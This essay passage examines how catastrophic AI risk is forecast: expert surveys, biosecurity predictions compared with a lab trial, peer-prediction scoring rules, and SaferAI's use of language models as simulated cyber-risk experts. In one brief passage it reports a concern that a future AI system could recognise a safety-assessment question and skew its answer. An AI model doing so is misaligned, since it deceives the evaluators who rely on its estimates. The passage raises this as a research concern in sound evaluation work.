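The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher than the LEAP question's, but the financial thresholds are the same. The Delphi study also counted harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, such as a global collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the survey asked how likely each level of harm was to "occur from" a risk over five years. An expert could reasonably have added up many small losses, whereas the LEAP question required a single event. For example, the FBI put losses from cyber-enabled crime at nearly $21 billion in 2025. At that rate, they would pass $100 billion in five years without any single disaster, though AI plays a part in only some of that crime.

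The choice of average matters too. If eight experts say 5% and two say 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 22%. The 16% is also only a rough figure, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the experts' individual products. Suppose three experts put the probability of an event by 2050 at 20%, 60% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2031, if it comes by 2050, at 50%, 25% and 10%. The product of the medians is 15%, but multiplying each expert's two figures gives 10%, 15% and 9%, with a median of 10%.

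The answer format may have raised the Delphi figures. An expert with no idea how severe the harm would be might divide the 100 points evenly, giving catastrophe 20%. The scale also had a gap between "severe", which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", so some experts may have rounded up a loss of, for example, $50 billion. Wording can also strongly affect estimates of small probabilities. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, asking for the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage reportedly lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. Experts are probably less sensitive to this, but nobody knows by how much.

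The respondents also differed. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered through a public form. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, and each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 experts. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey, and who study a particular risk, may be unusually worried about it. When the same experts were asked to assume practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. LEAP forecasters could already take the possibility of such measures into account.

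The two surveys don't clearly contradict each other. Any one of these differences could account for a gap between 16% and 21%, but the published results can't show which one did. The Delphi figures also can't be combined into an overall risk, because the experts didn't estimate one and the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% only if the risks were independent.

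An analyst comparing a system with experts should therefore give both the same question in the same format. Comparing the system only with the median expert forecast can also be misleading. In LEAP's early surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variance in forecasts, so a system that agrees with the median expert disagrees with many of the others.

Neither survey shows that its experts are accurate, but some of LEAP's forecasts will provide evidence soon. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the FBI to record $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. In an earlier forecast, from 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in September 2026. The experts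 had thought it more likely than not, but they had allowed 15 years for it.

### What happened to the forecasts of biological risk?

Biology provides a better test because researchers have since measured some of what experts predicted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

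Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. An AI system that had agreed with the panel about the date would also have been wrong.

The experts had also estimated the effect of safeguards, but these estimates remain untested. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

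In a later trial, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helped people do the laboratory work itself. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast how many novices would finish all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

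| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The earlier panel expected AI to do well on the virology test much later than it did, while the second group overestimated how much practical help AI would give. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, though they knew laboratory work better than anyone else in the study. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

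The second group also gave a median of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, even though AI had already met the condition under which the first panel had said 1.5%. The panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, so their forecasts don't necessarily conflict. Still, experts may react more strongly to a hypothetical result than to a real one. An analyst could find that a system agreed with "the experts" whether it said 0.3% or 1.5%.

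Of the 77 respondents, 65 answered again after seeing the trial results and each other's forecasts. Their median estimate fell to 0.2%, and the middle half of the estimates covered a narrower range. Respondents saw the results and the forecasts together, so Parry and colleagues' survey can't show how much of the new agreement came from the evidence and how much from people moving towards the group.

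### Scoring forecasters against each other

Tournament organisers face a similar problem when they want to reward careful forecasts on questions that won't resolve in time. Several methods score each person's answer against other people's answers instead of the outcome.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and judge well, each person's best strategy is to submit the most accurate answer they can work out.

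This reasoning depends on what people expect of each other. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. Careful work becomes the only stable choice if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do it and they all expect it to lead to the same number.

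A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't may also score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the forecaster still can't be sure that the other team will act on it, and friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance.

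Predicting what a panel will say also differs from predicting what will happen. titotal's blog post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute confused the two. A LEAP question asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The institute's report presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, and the institute later corrected the wording. In titotal's example, a person gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. That person should give a 36% chance that the panel chooses "rapid".

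Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second (the reciprocal group) for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group by random draw. The median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average (lower is better), was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the accuracy and reciprocal groups could easily be due to chance. On a second measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

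This is good evidence that people try to find the truth when they have to predict a skilled panel's forecasts. But the superforecasters on that panel could win prizes for matching the actual outcomes. On the hospital question, neither group would have an outcome to match, so the experiment did not test the method where it would be most useful. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams largely agreed, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that governments didn't adopt.

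**The Bayesian truth serum.** The economist Drazen Prelec proposed this method in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The main part of the score for answer *k* is

ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ),

where *x*ₖ is the share of people who gave that answer and *y*ₖ is the average share that people predicted (a geometric average). A second part rewards accurate predictions of the shares. Suppose 40% of a group of specialists say that the hospital attack would succeed, when the average prediction was 25%. Each of them earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. If the average prediction for "fail" was 75%, the other 60% each earn −0.22.

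Honest answers have an advantage because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes the attack would succeed should expect more people to share that view than those who disagree will predict. The proof requires a large group whose members start from the same background assumptions and expect each other to answer honestly. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the method to language models that tell users what they want to hear, and describes two cases in which the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero. In one, everybody already knows how common each opinion is, for example from a published poll. In the other, people give the same answer for different reasons.

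Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the truth serum made people more honest in online surveys. But the method is meant only to encourage honesty, and an honest specialist can still be wrong about hospitals.

**Self-resolving prediction markets.** In an ordinary prediction market, traders earn money when events prove them right. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays according to the final forecast instead. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If *r* is the final forecast, a trader who moves the forecast from *p* to *q* earns

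*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

A trader who raises the forecast from 20% to 30% gains 0.08 if the market closes at 40% and loses 0.05 if it closes at 15%. The last few traders get a flat fee, because too few people trade after them to provide a fair check. The flat fee also makes manipulation harder, because a trader whose payment depended on the very next forecast could gain by misleading the next person.

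Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is a stable strategy if traders are rational, start with the same assumptions and have independent evidence. Other strategies are stable too, such as everyone repeating the same number, but traders who did that would earn nothing, which gives them a reason to prefer honesty.

Experiments have mostly tested simpler markets of this kind. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that they were practically as accurate on average as otherwise identical markets that paid on real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, also covers an experiment in which self-resolving markets did slightly worse. The survey argues that there is little theoretical reason to expect them to succeed, because nothing outside the market anchors the price. One reply is that traders who need to coordinate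 will take the question at face value, since its subject is the one thing they can all expect each other to have in mind. This seems plausible for neutral questions, but less so when traders share a strong prejudice or when one of them has a reason to push the price.

### Can AI systems play these games?

Researchers have begun applying the same ideas to language models, partly because people can't check all of a model's answers. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes rewarding models based on each other's answers, without an answer key. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that honest answers earn the best score when all the models share the same starting assumptions. That condition is unrealistic, so the paper gives a second proof for a large and diverse pool of models that don't share them. Models trained on similar text may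 not be diverse enough for the second proof to apply.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether AI agents can learn from each other's trades. He gave them private clues and let them trade in a prediction market. In the easier versions, the typical market price combined the clues well. It did worse when an agent had to reason through more than two levels of what the others knew about each other, a limit close to that of people. More capable agents combined the clues better, but accuracy did not improve when the agents could talk or were told how they had done before.

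Galanis gave his agents different clues, but nine systems answering the hospital question would mostly have the same public reports. Suppose the market starts at 20%, and one report on ransomware should double the odds of success, raising the forecast to 33%. If five systems have read the report and each treats it as new evidence, they will double the odds five times and raise the forecast to 89%. Any of these systems paid according to that final forecast would profit, because it had moved the forecast in the direction the others then followed.

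The other methods can reward a shared mistake in the same way. Suppose the attack's true success rate is 5%, but most specialists believe it is about 20% because hospitals rarely report failed attacks. Under reciprocal scoring, a specialist who knows better still does best by predicting 20%. Under the truth serum, suppose 90% of the specialists say the rate is above 10% and the other 10% correctly say it is not, while the average predictions for those shares were 80% and 20%. Each specialist in the majority then scores 0.12, and each in the minority scores −0.69. Those in the minority would have had a positive score only if their view had been more common than people expected.

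### Predicting other people's views of extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used predictions of this kind on its long-run questions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 20% and 9%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants best at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

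People often use their own opinion as a guide to what others think, which would explain this more simply than the theory that people who understand others' reasoning also have better judgement. In a group where most estimates were low, a participant who gave 1% would find it easier to predict the others than one who gave 30%, even if the second was a better judge of the risk. Accuracy on the questions that had resolved by 2025 had no clear connection with beliefs about extinction, so it doesn't clearly favour the lower estimates either.

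The tournament also casts doubt on an assumption behind reciprocal scoring, that careful forecasters will arrive at roughly the same answer. Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds, despite prizes for persuading others. Some later blamed the format, in which they mostly exchanged written comments and could wait a week or more for a reply. The institute is testing whether skill at predicting peers' forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. The questions that resolve in 2030 will show whether participants with this skill also predicted events better.

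## How have AI estimates of cyber risk fared under these tests?

Researchers have applied several of these tests to estimates of latent rates like the one in the hospital question. SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks, used a language model to produce most of the thousands of such estimates it needed for the cyber risk models it published in December 2025.

### How the risk models work

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. Each risk model covers one kind of attack and estimates the yearly damage by multiplying four factors:

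yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To succeed, an attacker has to complete a series of steps, such as getting into the network, gaining administrator rights and moving between machines. The chance of success is itself the product of the estimated chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. With four steps at 50% each, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time.

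The modellers first estimate every factor for attackers who don't use AI, using crime statistics and past cases. They then estimate how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI model of a given ability, defined by the hardest task the model can reliably solve on one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported for rewards.

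Such a model multiplies its four factors together, so small changes compound. If AI raised each factor by 20%, the yearly damage would roughly double. Errors in the estimates compound in the same way.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached estimated the effect of AI. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and each estimate included a range and a reason. The experts revised their answers after a discussion. The process cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project. For the other eight models, the team used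 simulated experts.

### SaferAI's simulated experts

A simulated expert is a language model instructed to answer as a particular kind of specialist. SaferAI wrote five specialist personas and gave each to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model first worked out what skills a benchmark task required. It then proposed an estimate, considered whether it was over- or underconfident, and gave a final figure with a range. The team used a single round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates.

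One cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated estimates of AI's effect for implausible ones. The team had tested this kind of review on a model of attacks without AI. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all 12 to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. The reviewer in the test could also compare the figures with attacks he knew about, whereas nobody has that kind of experience with attackers whose AI can solve every BountyBench task.

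The team also checked the estimates for consistency. The simulated experts estimated the effect of the same AI model once from its Cybench score and once from its BountyBench score, and the two estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. The simulated experts were less consistent in the ransomware model, where they sometimes estimated that an AI would help attackers less if it could solve a harder task, although the prompt stated that it could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts' estimates of total risk did rise steadily with AI ability, perhaps partly because the experts saw all the tasks at once. The ranking of the tasks by difficulty may also have been wrong.

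The ransomware model allowed a direct comparison between the simulated experts and the human panel. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two estimates that are each 70% lower gives a total 91% lower, so the human estimates implied a much larger increase in damage from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large.

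The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

In two of the nine models, the simulated experts' answers implied that attackers using the best AI of late 2025 would do less damage than attackers without AI. One reason was that the language model expected current AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. Another was a side effect of its narrow ranges. SaferAI calculates the average of an uncertain quantity from a low value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a high value *b*:

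average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

Suppose that without AI the damage per attack is most likely $500,000 but could be anywhere from $100,000 to $3 million. The average is $850,000. A simulated expert says that AI will raise the most likely damage to $550,000, with a range of $400,000 to $800,000. The average falls to about $567,000, even though the expert raised the most likely figure, because the narrower range leaves out the very expensive attacks.

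SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions and said in its summary that it had not yet compared the models with real incidents.

### Predicting scores that were already known

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts more thoroughly in the revised 2026 version of *Scalable Delphi*. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, so the two projects are not fully independent.

Their procedure imitates a Delphi study. Five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, read the same briefing and each give an estimate with written reasons. A language model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and main arguments without attributing them. The experts then revise their estimates, and the panel's estimate is usually their mean or median. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study this way took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude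 Opus 4.1.

Lorenz and Fritz began with their first necessary condition, accuracy on similar questions with known answers. They used AI agents' success rates on Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit 1,507 software flaws. For each question, they hid one agent's score, showed the simulated experts the other agents' scores and a description of each agent, and asked them to estimate the missing score. The simulated experts answered in one round without a mediator, so this part of the study did not test the effect of discussion.

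| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true scores, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with true scores, Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Average error, GPT-5.1 (percentage points) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Average error, Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Average error of guessing the other agents' mean | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

These results are good, and the estimates could hardly have been much closer. Cybench and BountyBench have only 40 tasks each, so an agent with a true success rate of 30% would typically score about 6 percentage points above or below that by chance. Two of the three open models that Lorenz and Fritz tested did about as well, but the third, Llama-4 Maverick, had an average error of 10.8 points on Cybench.

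The estimates also separated strong agents from weak ones. GPT-5.1's Brier score across the three benchmarks was 0.129. This is the base-rate term of 0.163, minus 0.040 for discrimination, plus only 0.006 for miscalibration.

The BountyBench correlation makes the estimates look better than they were. The agents did three different jobs, and they fixed between 25% and 90% of the flaws but detected at most 12.5%. Estimating each score as the average for its job is therefore enough to get a correlation of 0.79. Within a single job, the correlation between the panels' estimates and the true scores was 0.71.

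The models had probably not memorised the answers. BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 ended. Some Cybench scores were older, so Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to state those scores without seeing any others. GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, roughly three to four times as much as when they could see other scores.

This check also shows how much the other agents' scores helped. An analyst asking about the hospital has no measured success rates for 19 similar hospitals, so in that respect the question is closer to the version of the test with errors of 13 to 19 points. However, that version asked for a remembered score and gave the models no descriptions to reason from.

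### Hiding the evidence

A reliable estimator should do worse when it has less relevant information. Lorenz and Fritz tested this by repeating the predictions with the agents' names and descriptions hidden, with the benchmark's description hidden, and with both hidden.

| Correlation with true scores | BountyBench (within each job) | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything hidden | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
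| Nothing hidden | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Negative correlations such as −0.40 are a sign of guesswork and don't mean that the models ranked the agents backwards. A forecaster who knows nothing and always gives the average of the visible scores gets a correlation of exactly −1, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest.

Nearly all of the improvement came from revealing the agents. Describing the benchmark alone made almost no difference. The simulated experts mainly used their knowledge of which AI models are stronger, which is useful for this task but helps little on the hospital question. Most of the evidence on that question is a description of the attacker and the target, and this test gives little reason to think the models use such descriptions well.

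The simulated experts' reasons also changed. With everything hidden, one expert noticed that the scores formed a rough progression and estimated 32.5% to fill a gap in it. With the names visible, the same expert reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than two Claude models but stronger than OpenAI's o3-mini, and estimated 30%. Lorenz and Fritz call both estimates reasonable. But SaferAI's cyber report gives GPT-4o's score on Cybench as 12.5%. If that was the hidden score, the estimate made with the names visible was still 17.5 percentage points too high.

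The simulated experts also gave a plausible range with each estimate, and these ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals, because the experts did not have to aim for any particular level of confidence. The ranges are therefore a poor guide to how far off an estimate might be, which a risk analyst would still want to know. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent on the list, so the panel had to estimate beyond the range of its evidence.

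### Two human panels that disagreed

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated experts with people, in one case using a pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In a two-hour online workshop, seven cybersecurity experts in two groups estimated the chance that a criminal group would successfully create malware with the help of an AI model. They started from a 25% chance without AI, then made an estimate for each of five Cybench tasks, assuming it was the hardest one the model could solve. The fastest human teams had needed seven minutes for the easiest task and five and a half hours for the hardest.

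The groups reached different conclusions. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve the hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware development, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. The researchers discarded some answers from two experts who misunderstood the question. On the fourth task, that left three people in group A, who answered 55% to 60%, and two in group B, who both answered 33%.

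The simulated panels answered the same questions. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Lorenz and Fritz point out that the AI panel was closer to group A than group B was. But by the same figures, GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from group B. Opus 4.1 differed from group A by 12.8 points and generally gave higher estimates, so it must have been nearly 30 points from group B.

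The groups disagreed about whether hacking puzzles are good evidence of what an AI can do for criminals. GPT-5.1's estimates matched those of group A, which thought they are, but this doesn't show that group A was right. The study came out after both models' training data ended, so its figures could not have been in that data, though the models may have learned group A's view from other sources.

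All the panels gave higher estimates for harder tasks, as expected. This is fairly weak evidence, because some of the human experts said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had nudged their answers upwards. The estimates for a task called Unbreakable were more revealing. The human experts estimated 30% to 39%, noting that the task had taken people a long time to solve but wasn't especially difficult technically. The AI panels estimated 51% to 61%, perhaps because they relied more on the solving time.

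### The ransom question

In the comparison with SaferAI's nine human experts, the AI panels were close to the human medians on most of the probabilities, but their estimates of the average ransom were much lower. At the lowest level of AI ability, the median first-round answer was $180,000 for GPT-5.1 and $175,000 for Opus 4.1, compared with $550,000 for the human experts.

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the simulated experts' reasoning. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks, so four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The human experts had started from the $550,000 average payment.

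The AI panels' reading fits the literal wording better, but Lorenz and Fritz say the question was meant to be about victims who pay. A risk model that uses the wrong figure will be off by a factor of more than three. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the intended meaning, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's median then stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability, while Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

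Discussion had made the problem harder to see. In the Opus 4.1 panel, one expert first answered $575,000, the only answer that used the intended meaning. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, that expert lowered its answer to $275,000, explaining that its first answer was an outlier. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the expert in the same position kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

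This example shows that an analyst can learn from a system's reasoning, although the written explanations were not always enough. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the $165,000 appeared only in the reasoning traces, which the model produces before its answer. In the explanations accompanying its estimates, the model mentioned only things like "modest increases". Lorenz and Fritz investigated this question because the AI and human answers disagreed. If both panels had misread it in the same way, nothing would have drawn attention to the mistake.

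### When the reasons don't explain the number

Reading the reasons was less useful for the numbers of attackers and attacks. The table shows the median final answers for an AI at the highest level of ability. The last row multiplies the two medians, so it is only a rough figure.

| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
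| Attacks per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

Opus 4.1's figures imply about 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. Both panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a limited supply of criminal services, about equally often, but they disagreed about how much these obstacles would hold attackers back. Lorenz and Fritz had another language model label 1,862 explanations from the human and AI panels with 11 patterns of reasoning, such as mentioning a technical limit. After they accounted for which panel had answered and which question it was answering, the patterns explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates.

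In SaferAI's own comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human experts. Here GPT-5.1 was also somewhat lower, while Opus 4.1 was far higher. So whether the estimates are above or below the experts' depends on the language model. This is a serious concern for the eight SaferAI risk models in which Sonnet 4.5, and no human, estimated AI's effect.

Using five personas doesn't solve this problem. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the average estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

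The simulated experts' closer agreement didn't mean that they knew more, because between rounds they had received only a summary of each other's answers and no new evidence. People also move towards the group, but the spread of the human answers fell by only about a quarter, while Opus 4.1's fell by more than half. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from the differences between language models. An analyst with the hospital question would learn more by asking three different models once than by running one model through three rounds of discussion.

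### A test on sea levels

To see whether the method works outside cybersecurity, Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. The specialists gave a median and a 5% to 95% range for several dates up to 2300, under low and high warming. Lorenz and Fritz combined the answers with equal weights, using only the 14 sets of human answers that were complete enough.

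For 2050 under high warming, both AI panels had a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120 millimetres. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human one, while Opus 4.1's was 2.6 times as high as GPT-5.1's and much closer to the human median. The original study may have been in the models' training data, so closer agreement would have been weak evidence. The large gaps suggest that the models were not simply repeating the study.

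Lorenz and Fritz conclude that across the three studies, AI panels' estimates are close to human panels' near known baselines and diverge when the questions concern much more capable AI or more distant dates. The overall pattern is clear, but the ice-sheet result for 2050 fits it poorly. Although 2050 was the nearest date in that study, the AI medians already differed from the specialists' by a factor of almost two. If the specialists were right, a coastal planner who relied on the AI panel would have prepared for about half the sea-level rise.

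They then gave GPT-5.1 measurements from after 2018, which showed that the ice sheets had contributed almost exactly what the earlier trend implied. Its medians fell by 11% to 28%. The median for 2300 under high warming fell by 20%, from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A fall is sensible when measurements show no acceleration, but nobody knows whether a few years of data should lower an estimate for 2300 by 20%, by 2% or not at all, and Lorenz and Fritz make no claim about the right amount. Unlike on the benchmarks, they could check only that the new evidence changed the estimates, not whether it made them more accurate.

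### How much validation is possible?

An AI agent that succeeds on a benchmark may still fail against a real target, where it might also have to avoid a security team or collect a ransom. Some of SaferAI's experts raised a similar problem, saying that the benchmark task they were given had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of its authors said that relying on two benchmarks was probably the approach's main limitation.

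Lorenz and Fritz reply that the task allows only partial validation. Results on related tasks, responses to evidence and agreement with experts can support an estimate but never prove it. They add that human experts' estimates have always had the same limitation. This is a fair defence against anyone who demands proof, but a less convincing reason to stop at benchmarks, since researchers could test the method on quantities much closer to real attacks.

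Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), several of whom are from SaferAI, reached a similar view in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* after a workshop with 22 experts. They consider simulated experts promising but say researchers still have to show that the estimates are accurate in absolute terms. They also worry about circularity, because language models would be estimating the dangers of language models. A future system that recognised such a question as part of a safety assessment might skew its answer, and comparing it with other systems of the same kind might not reveal this.

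SaferAI has suggested two better tests. One is to check whether crime statistics change as its models predict. For example, one model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each attacker will carry out many more ransomware attacks that both lock and steal files. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. But criminals' methods are changing at the same time as AI, so it would be hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused.

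The other is to record predictions before a controlled trial in which some people attempt an attack with AI and others without it. For the hospital question, the trial could use a copy of a hospital's network, and the simulated experts would predict each group's success rate. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was a test of this kind in biology, and most human forecasters predicted its results poorly.

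## What if the argument behind the number is wrong?

Controlled trials can test the separate factors in a risk estimate, such as the chance that an attacker gets into a network. But even if every factor is right, the total can be wrong, because the argument that combines them may leave out a way for the attack to succeed or treat linked steps as independent.

Suppose a system considers one route into the hospital's network, a deceptive email followed by three more steps, and correctly gives it a 6% chance of success. If the attackers can also try a supplier's maintenance account, with an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one route works is about 20%.

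Treating linked steps as independent can cause an equally large error. Suppose the 6% comes from multiplying four steps that each succeed half the time across all hospitals. If each step works 90% of the time at the half of hospitals with weak security and 10% of the time at the rest, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time on average. An attacker who has completed the first step is probably in a weakly defended hospital, where the next step will probably work too. For SaferAI's cyber risk models, estimators are asked for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, which solves this problem only if they adjust their estimates accordingly.

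Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, usually without good reason. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every link between inputs is hard, since ten inputs form 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues also warn that models covering only some scenarios may give just a lower bound on the risk.

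The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) shows how much an assumption about independence can change a risk estimate. Its analysts needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, would all fail. Each rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred affected every rod, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. The analysts took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind".

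### Adding the chance of a flaw

A published risk estimate is really the probability of the disaster if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The total is

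0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. Halving the report's own figure would therefore lower the total only to about 10.5 in a million, while halving the chance of a flaw would lower it to about 6.

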